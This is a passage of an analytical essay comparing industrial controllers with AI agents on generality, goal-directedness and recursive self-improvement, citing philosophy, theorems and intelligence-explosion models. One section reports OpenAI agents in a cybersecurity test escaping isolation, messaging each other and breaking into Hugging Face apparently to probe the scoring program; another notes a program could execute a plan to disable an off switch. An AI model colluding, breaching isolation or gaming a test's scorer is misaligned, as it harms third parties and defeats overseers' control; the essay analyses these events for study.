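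Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of people is small and biased. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap between forecasts and practice is growing.

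Marcus's other objection, that the tasks are nearly all software, matters more for generality. A longer horizon on these tasks shows that a model can do longer jobs of a kind it could already do. Likewise, a PLC that runs a pump for ten years without a fault is no more general than one that runs it for a week.

### When an uneven system counts as general

In July, Alberto marvelled in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that a model capable of research mathematics scored 7.8% on games most people could beat. Whether such a system is general depends partly on how often it must succeed at a task for that task to count. Suppose one system succeeds 70% of the time at each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds at seven of them and always fails at three. Both average 70%. If a task counts only when a system succeeds at least 60% of the time, the first system covers ten tasks and the second covers seven. At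 a 90% threshold, the first covers none and the second still covers seven. Morris and colleagues' definition of generality needs such a threshold, and changing it can reverse which system ranks as more general.

Uneven ability alone can't disqualify a system from being general, because people's abilities are uneven too. Chollet notes that we find our way easily in two dimensions, less easily in three and hardly at all in four. We are also good at finding the shortest route through a few points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest.

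People can often close a gap in their abilities through practice, whereas a language model's developers usually close its gaps for it, by training a new model or changing the harness. On Kriuk's view of narrowness, that makes the developers the ones who adapt. A model that works out the rules of a strange game while playing it is closing a small gap for itself, so Astra's result is better evidence of generality than a high score on familiar questions would be. No fixed PLC program does this, but adaptive controllers do it for a single number and language models do it within a conversation. The evidence therefore fits a threshold between systems that can't learn a new task and systems that can, with very large differences of degree among those that can.

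Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually every domain, so a system with uneven abilities could be far better than anyone at mathematics or at breaking into computers and still not meet it because of a few remaining gaps. People would have to deal with such a system long before it met the definition.

For now, a language model's success at one task is weaker evidence that it will succeed at another than a person's success would be. If an engineer can prove new theorems and write sound pump programs, a plant manager can reasonably assume that the engineer will remember to check that the gripper has closed before raising the lift. With a language model, the manager has to test that separately.

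## Goals, from the thermostat to the AI agent

A manager who knows what an engineer is trying to achieve can often predict what the engineer will do in situations nobody has tested. Knowing an AI agent's goal would be just as useful, if it has one. People already say that a controller such as a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room at 20 °C, but they may not mean the same thing when they say an AI agent is trying to do something.

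### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

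Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. They argue that not all machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands aren't moving towards any final position. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target has a purpose built into how it works. It uses negative feedback, meaning that the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next.

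Suppose one PLC fills a tank by running the pump for ten minutes, while another runs the pump until a float switch closes. If the tank starts half full, the first PLC will overfill it and the second won't, because only the second gets a signal during pumping that shows whether the goal, a full tank, has been reached.

Feedback can also go wrong. If a machine that follows a moving light turns too far, it may overcorrect and swing more and more widely until it loses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar problem in people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum controls feedback in the nervous system.

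They ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it needs. An amoeba moves towards whatever attracts it. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. They thought the ability to reach higher orders might be one thing that sets people apart from other mammals.

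On this account, a thermostat and an AI agent both have purposes, but the agent's behaviour involves much more prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues said that no qualitative difference between machines and living things had appeared "so far". But their method could easily miss one, since they looked only at a system's inputs and outputs and deliberately ignored its internal organisation.

### Three beliefs and one goal

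John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, went further and said that thermostats have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he gave a household thermostat only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it has beliefs.

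McCarthy thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes something if this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Whether it is useful is a separate question, and he accepted that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand a thermostat. But when it was once too hot upstairs in his own house, talking about false beliefs gave him two sensible things to check: whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, and whether the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; the control system was trying to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck.

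McCarthy chose the thermostat because he wanted a theory of belief that covered the simplest cases as well as the hard ones. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), he compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. Arithmetic works better if it includes both, although nobody would have invented numbers just to count single objects.

He did not use complexity as his test, pointing out that a car is more complex than a thermostat yet it is hard to think of anything a car believes.

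The philosopher John Searle thought it was absurd to say that a thermostat has beliefs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) says that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise must be false. Real beliefs can be nervous or confident, dogmatic or superstitious, and he didn't think that a "hunk of metal on the wall" could have such beliefs. If it could, minds would be everywhere, and AI researchers would have lost the distinction between minds and other things that they were supposed to explain. In Searle's view, we say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature because our tools extend our own purposes.

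Searle admitted that he was asserting this point about thermostats, not arguing for it. His argument was about programs in general. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for matching Chinese characters to other characters, so well that his answers look like a native speaker's. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that following a program is never enough for understanding.

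McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never said all machines have beliefs, only those best described as having them. For example, an adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is hot. The child already knows what fooling somebody means, so this explains more than a lecture on electrical contacts would.

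If Searle is right, people differ in kind from programmed machines, but a thermostat and a language model don't differ from each other in this respect, since neither understands anything. His argument therefore doesn't support the view that a superintelligence would differ in kind from a PLC because it would have goals. It also gives no reason to think a superintelligence would be easier to control. A program might carry out a good plan for disabling a switch without understanding it, just as the man in Searle's example gives good answers without understanding them.

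### What a richer system adds

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, agreed with McCarthy about thermostats but was more interested in how they differ from us. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can work it out from physics, assume the thing will do what it was designed to do, or treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett called the third way the intentional stance. He held that anything whose behaviour we can predict this way, reliably and in detail, really does have beliefs.

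This seems to include far too much. Dennett considered the lectern he was speaking from, which one could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it was already there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already. Dennett excluded the lectern because the description adds no predictive power.

Attributing a goal to the rung that fills the tank works little better. If its goal were a full tank, the pump would start whenever the water level fell, but it stays off until somebody presses Start. Changing the goal to "fill the tank when asked, then stop" only restates the rung's logic.

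A thermostat just about qualifies, though Dennett thought even three beliefs about a room were too many to attribute to it. An engineer could connect the same device to different equipment and use it to control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, because nothing inside it is specifically about heat. PID controllers are also general in this way, so engineers can use the same block in a PLC program for a vat and a motor.

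Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. Its makers give it an eye that can recognise people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it could do fewer other jobs without being reorganised internally. Eventually it would suit hardly any job except heating that house, and then it makes sense to say that its internal states are about heat and that house.

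In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), an unfinished draft, McCarthy describes a similar thermostat that knows which temperature each family member prefers and ranks the members partly by how loudly they speak. Someone who finds the room too hot might suspect that the thermostat considers grandpa more important, or has mistaken them for grandpa. With a thermostat this complex, it would be hard to explain the temperature any other way without reading the technical manual.

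Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. The differences are of degree, but they are so great that we learn very little about a person's inner workings by understanding a thermostat's.

Dennett's argument depends on a system's connections to one particular environment, so it fits language models awkwardly. If a language model has beliefs at all, they include beliefs about heat, boilers and Winnipeg, yet a company can use the same model to diagnose pumps and write contracts. Dennett's improved thermostat becomes harder to use for anything else as it gets richer, whereas language models have become both richer and easier to use for other things.

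### Agents and devices

Dennett left it to people's judgement whether the intentional stance is worth using. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn that judgement into a calculation. An observer describes a system in two ways, as a device that maps inputs to outputs and as an agent that tries to achieve something. The observer then works out how probable the system's actual behaviour is under each description. If both descriptions were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

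P(agent) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability that an agent would produce the observed behaviour, averaged over the goals it might have, and D is the probability that a device would produce that behaviour, averaged over the rules it might follow.

Consider a driverless cart that can turn left or right at each junction in a factory. An observer could describe it as an agent or as a device. Described as an agent, the cart has one of four equally likely destinations and takes the correct turn for its destination 90% of the time. Described as a device, it has a fixed rule for each type of junction, such as "turn left at a red sign", and follows the rule 90% of the time. The observer doesn't know the rules. Suppose the cart always turns towards the loading bay, and its turns fit none of the other destinations well.

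| What the cart has done | A | D | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the same type of junction six times | 0.13 | 0.27 | 33% |
| Met six different types once each | 0.13 | 0.016 | 89% |
| Met twelve different types once each | 0.07 | 0.0002 | 99.7% |

In the first row, one rule explains all six turns. There were two possible rules and four possible destinations, so D is ½ × 0.9⁶ and A is ¼ × 0.9⁶. In the second row, the agent description still needs only one destination, but the device description needs six separate rules. Each rule had an even chance of pointing the right way, so D falls to (½)⁶.

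Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the "knife edge", because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the target" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can choose a move without looking ahead, is much easier to describe by its goal. A description of it as a device would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

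By this test, a system can be an agent without planning anything. Hand-written programs might qualify too. An observer who had never seen the specification of CERN's accelerator-access system could predict much of its behaviour by assuming that it wants to keep people away from the beam. The result also depends on what the observer knows, since the engineers who wrote the specification would see the same system as a device. The test is therefore useful for deciding how to describe a machine, but it is a poor way to establish that two machines differ in kind.

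### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two problems with this approach. When a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is so simple that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description. The approach also considers only what a system does, so it can attribute a goal to something that produces an effect by accident. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size can block a pipe perfectly without trying to stop the water.

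They propose asking what a system would do if its actions affected the world differently. An agent, by their definition, would change its behaviour, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right, and otherwise it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slides the other way the rest of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

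0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left and lets the mouse find this out over many trials. If the mouse starts going left, the cheese was part of the reason for its choice. The experimenter can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that learned this would set off away from the cheese in order to reach it.

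Suppose somebody replaces a room's heater with a machine that cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the machine on, which makes the room colder, so the machine stays on. Because the thermostat does not adapt, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have built the thermostat to switch on when the room got hot. On this account, the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent, and the goal of a comfortable room belongs to that larger system. This is close to Searle's view that our tools extend our purposes.

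They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. If the environment changed, training would produce a different policy (the rule the system uses to choose its actions), so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

AI agents built on language models are harder to classify. Their parameters are fixed, but their behaviour can still change when their actions have new effects. If someone tells a maintenance agent that the "stop" command now starts the pump, it may well stop using that command without being retrained. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar ability when it worked out the controls of the ARC-AGI-3 games. By contrast, a PLC with a fixed program can't use the information that a command now has a different effect.

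The model can be described as following one complicated rule that never changed and always included what to do after being told about a reversed command. A person can be described the same way, since the brain at birth might include a rule for responding to everything that happens later. The range of changes a system can cope with without help from its makers is what matters in practice.

Some controllers can handle a narrow range of changes. The adaptive controller with the limescaled heater adjusts when its heating becomes less effective, but it wouldn't respond if higher temperatures began to spoil the product. So this test separates a plain thermostat not only from an AI agent but also from a slightly better controller.

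### Does a good controller need a model?

A system seems to need some sort of model of the world to cope with changes in the effects of its actions. In their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that appears to make such a model necessary even for simple controllers. If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", a good thermostat would contain a representation of the room, and one supposed difference between controllers and AI would disappear.

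Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Suppose water flows into a tank at 1, 2 or 3 litres a second, and a controller chooses how fast to let it out. To keep the level steady, the controller must match each inflow rate with an equal outflow rate. Conant and Ashby measured success by how little the result varies, and they proved that the simplest controller that does as well as possible gives one fixed response to each state of the system. In the theorem, "model" means only this matching of responses to states.

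The AI researcher John Wentworth set out the main objections to the theorem in a 2021 essay, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. If every state calls for the same response, a controller that always does the same thing, such as a rock in a pipe, counts as a model. The theorem also equates success with low variation. By that standard, a controller that always lets out 1 litre a second less than comes in is perfect, because the tank fills at a constant rate, even though it eventually overflows.

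Wentworth repaired the theorem by requiring the controller to store what it has observed before it receives one of many possible goals. The controller has to keep anything that might matter for any of those goals, so what it stores is much more like a real model.

In 2025, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues proved that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. They stress that the observer supplies this interpretation and that the beliefs may be trivial. McCarthy made almost exactly the same point about thermostats.

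### What long goals require

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves a stronger result for systems that can pursue many different goals over many steps. The earlier *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) used a related method, which mixes two versions of an environment in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the best decision changes. Something about the environment can be inferred from that proportion.

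The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent can achieve any goal up to a certain number of steps long nearly as often as the best possible agent would.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see how such an agent would respond to every goal can work out approximately how its environment behaves. Suppose a valve jams 20% of the time. An experimenter has the agent choose one of two goals by pressing a button, then operate the valve ten times. If the agent presses the left button, its goal is for the valve to jam at most k times; if it presses the right, the goal is more than k jams. The agent's choice shows which result it treats as more likely.

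- When k is 1, the chance of no more than one jam is 38%, so a good agent presses the right button.
- When k is 2, the chance of no more than two jams is 68%, so it presses the left button.

The switch comes at two jams in ten, which suggests that the valve jams about 20% of the time. With ten trials, the switch would come at the same place if the true figure were 22%, but with a hundred trials it would move from 20 jams to 22. Longer goals therefore give a more precise estimate. An agent that makes mistakes might switch at slightly the wrong point, but the theorem limits how far off the estimate can be. This limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the goals' length, so goals a hundred times longer reduce it to about a tenth.

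The result is different for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. An agent with one attempt to open either of two valves only has to know which is more likely to open. It makes the same choice whether their chances are 90% and 60% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform perfectly without its behaviour revealing any more about how likely the outcomes are than anyone could have guessed.

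This looks like a threshold between a simple controller and a planner. A thermostat can work without a model of the room, but a system that handles many long goals well needs something equivalent to a model of its environment. The length of the goals largely explains this difference, so it would be a superficial difference in kind in Adler's sense. But the model appears gradually. For goals of two or three steps, the guarantee is so loose that it establishes almost nothing, and it tightens as the goals get longer.

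The threshold also doesn't cleanly separate industrial control from AI. A refinery's model predictive controller plans many steps ahead, using a model that engineers gave it. No real AI agent meets all the assumptions. A maintenance agent can't observe the inside of a pump, and it can't undo the damage to a burnt-out motor. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model when it chooses, since an enormous table of correct answers to every possible goal would "contain" the same model.

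### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The best-known real case is July's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR cautiously concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

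The rival reading is that the agents had no goals of their own and were just following a badly specified task. LeCun said something like this when he blamed the designers of the test environments. Someone had told the agents to do well on a test, and nobody had managed to rule out the method they used.

The two readings are more compatible than they sound. A PLC can also have a badly specified task, but an engineer can read its program and find the instruction that causes the trouble. No such instruction told the agents to investigate the scoring program. If METR is right, investigating it was an intermediate goal that the agents formed because of their task and training. We would expect this above a threshold in planning ability. The task and training may well explain it completely, so it is not evidence of a radical difference.

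The incident is much weaker evidence of what the agents ultimately wanted. Learning how a test is scored would help an agent that wants a high score, one that wants to finish the task properly, and one that is imitating the hackers it has read about. This overlap is expected under arguments about instrumental convergence, and it means that seeking something useful for many goals is poor evidence of any particular one. The messages agents write to themselves and each other are further evidence, but a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its behaviour.

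A goal that fits a system's past behaviour can also fail to predict what it will do in new situations. *grokking the intentional stance*, a LessWrong post, notes that such predictions need extra assumptions, for example about how the system works inside or what its training tends to produce. We have the wiring diagram for a thermostat, whereas for these agents researchers have a record of what they did. Any explanation also has to cover the about 500 agents that didn't join in.

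Experiments like the one with the mouse could narrow down the possibilities. Researchers could repeat the test in a sealed environment and convincingly tell the agents that their score was final. If the agents then left the scoring program alone, the score was probably their reason for investigating it. If they kept investigating, they must have had some other reason or not have believed what they were told.

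## Self-improvement, singularity and takeoff

What researchers learn about one AI agent's goals may not hold for the next model, and AI companies now use their agents to help build the next model. If systems that are better at most things are also better at building AI, each could help make a more capable successor. AI ability might then rise from human level to superintelligence with little further work by people. Many of the people who expect superintelligence soon think it will arrive this way.

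### The argument from Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, wrote the argument down in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) it takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
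3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good added that people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The first step is a definition, and the second is hard to deny. The third is questionable because a machine that can design a better one might achieve only a slight improvement, and might need decades to do it.

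In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that minds more intelligent than ours would make much faster progress, and would create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to the arrival of humans, who can adapt faster than other animals because they can try out ideas in their heads instead of relying on natural selection. He called the event a singularity because he thought our ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

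Any number of steps can fit into a limited time if the intervals between them shrink fast enough. If the first new generation of machines takes two years and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, all of them arrive within 20 years, however many there are. If each generation takes two years instead, 50 generations take a century.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). It has three premises:

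1. Before long there will be AI, meaning a machine as intelligent as a person.
2. If there is AI, then soon afterwards there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards there will be AI++, a superintelligence.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers supported the first by arguing that the brain is a machine, and the second by arguing that people can probably extend whatever method produced AI. Prinz (2012) describes the support for the third as a simple induction: if intelligence of any degree n exists, we can expect degree n + 1.

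That induction has a gap, because the improvements may shrink. Suppose a machine at the human level builds one that is 10% better, which builds one that is 5% better than itself, then 2.5%, and so on. No machine in the series gets more than about 21% above the human level. If the gain stays at 10%, the fiftieth successor is over 100 times better than the first machine. Chalmers knew this, and assumed that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He thought denying this assumption was the most promising way to resist his argument. In his reply to more than two dozen commentaries, he was mildly disappointed that nobody had tried.

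The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The objection has some force, since "10% more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. But Chalmers also argued that the explosion doesn't need a general measure of intelligence, only some ability that helps a system build systems with more of the same ability. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate, and people can at least try to measure it.

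### What AI adds to older feedback loops

A PLC does not help design its successor, and the rung that fills the tank stays the same until somebody edits it. A PID controller that retunes its own constants does improve itself, but it stops once the constants suit the process.

Compilers come closer to self-improvement. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run, and since a compiler is also a program, it can translate itself. Suppose engineers write one that produces faster programs than the old one did. They translate it first with the old compiler and then with itself, and the second copy runs faster than the first. A third round changes nothing because both copies follow the same translation rules, so the compiler can't improve further until somebody thinks of a better rule.

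Chip-design software has helped to improve its successors for decades, because engineers use it to design the better chips that later versions run on. But people supplied the ideas, and finding them took ever more effort. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that maintaining the usual rate of progress in chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

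An AI agent can look for the better translation rule itself by reading the compiler's code, trying hundreds of changes and keeping those that help. The same agent can then work on training methods or data, and AI companies can copy it. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper's 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

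So a system that helps to improve its successor differs from a PLC, but ordinary software has long done this too. AI would bring something new if each improvement sped up the next enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

### A toy model

Let C be the amount of AI research that a company's systems can do, with 1 as the starting level, and suppose it grows like this:

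growth in C per year = 0.5 × C^p

The exponent p sets how strongly present ability affects further growth. Dividing the growth rate by C gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to C^(p − 1). As C rises, the percentage growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

| p | C after 2 years | C after 10 years | Years taken by the first three doublings |
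|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12 | 1.7, 2.3, 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 |
| 2 | Infinite | Infinite | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |

If p is 1.1, C becomes infinite after 20 years, but if p is 0.9, C reaches only 1,024 in that time, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

All the doublings fit into a finite time only when p is above 1. This is what Adler called a superficial difference in kind, because a critical value of p fully explains it, even though p itself can rise smoothly.

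An observer in the first two years could hardly tell which side of the threshold they were on, because the results for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by only about 11%, and real measurements of AI progress are much less precise than that. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that extreme explosion scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

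No real quantity becomes infinite. If p is 2, the twentieth doubling would take about a minute, and nobody can train and deploy a model that quickly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting faster research. Chips, energy and the speed of light also set limits.

But a limit doesn't necessarily prevent the surge. Suppose growth follows the p = 2 formula until C approaches a ceiling of 1,000:

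growth in C per year = 0.5 × C² × (1 − C/1,000)

C takes a year to go from 1 to 2 and about another year to go from 2 to 500. A few days later it is close to the ceiling and has almost stopped growing. The height of the ceiling matters far more than its existence, and nobody knows how high it is for AI research.

### Objections to the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad makes the fullest case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He says that defenders of the hypothesis need strong evidence because they predict extraordinarily fast growth over a long period, and he finds little. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that physical resources run out. He also points out that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example,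 exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear growth in programs' ratings.

The chess example depends on the scale. Ratings are designed so that every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. A steady rise in rating therefore means an exponential rise in the odds. Measuring AI research involves a similar choice of scale. Thorstad's point about ideas is stronger, because people have observed it in many industries, and it lowers p.

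The parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes 80% of a research project's time and AI does it ten times faster, the project takes 20% + 8% = 28% of the original time, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only five times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already has this problem, because people can't review code fast enough as Claude writes more of it.

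Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same reasoning to the software that trains models. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of computing, and AI makes only the second one 100 times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, just under a twofold gain. They expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve limits it. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that.

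The computing power needed for experiments may be the worst bottleneck in AI self-improvement. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company had enough chips for 1,000 large experiments a month, a million AI researchers could each run one every 83 years. Some improvements in algorithms help only in larger training runs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips might gain little from them.

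Those who expect an explosion reply that automated researchers would choose their experiments better, run smaller ones and write code that wastes less computing. A 2025 attempt to estimate how far research labour can replace experiments was inconclusive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds that revenue from better AI buys more chips. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Critics dispute that condition because they think some tasks will remain hard to automate for a long time.

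### Returns to software research

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examined whether diminishing returns would stop an intelligence explosion even if AI did all the research. They considered a company that has a fixed number of chips and improves only its software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Their best guess was about 1.2, but the plausible range ran from well below 1 to well above it.

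This r is a different quantity from the toy model's p, although both have a threshold at 1. Let β measure how quickly ideas become harder to find, so that when software gets 1% better, the same effort produces about β% slower growth. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, then

p = 1 + β × (r − 1)

If β is 0.5, an r of 1.2 gives a p of 1.1 and an r of 0.8 gives a p of 0.9. Eth and Davidson's best guess would therefore put the process just above the threshold, where the early years look much like ordinary exponential growth.

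The data behind r are poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill explain that earlier estimates for language models measured research effort partly by the number of papers published in the field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from the rest of AI. They want AI companies to run experiments instead. For example, a company could give some teams extra staff and others extra computing power, then compare their progress.

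Chan, Winter and colleagues use more optimistic figures. According to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese report on their paper, central estimates of r for three areas of AI research run from about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research and such returns continued, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) says they accept that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

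### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. In September it introduced an index that rates each kind of research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large pieces under close direction. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

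Anthropic, which sells Claude, made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the rating, but the exact figure is less reliable.

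OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduced one of its charts, writes that the median researcher's daily AI spending there rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

All these figures measure how much AI does or costs, but an intelligence explosion requires faster progress. A company could raise the share of work that AI leads by giving it thousands of small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is close to a doubling, but a faster pace could also come from more chips or staff.

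AI does worse where people have already found the easy improvements. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster over 82 steps. The models started from a recent record, and each could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they contributed little. By METR's very rough estimate, each further 1% gain had taken people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that quickly picks all the apples it can reach and leaves the rest to people. On this view, a new model brings a burst of improvements, and then progress slows until a model arrives that can find harder ones.

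### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to say which side of the threshold AI research is on. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their calculations. As two of them explain in a note published by METR (2026), some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to research with no people in it. They ask instead whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. In their model it would if

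return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of software on AI ability > 1

They measure AI ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

- The return to research is about 1. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which takes about 15% per point.

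They then estimate the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies from that time had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That is well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high.

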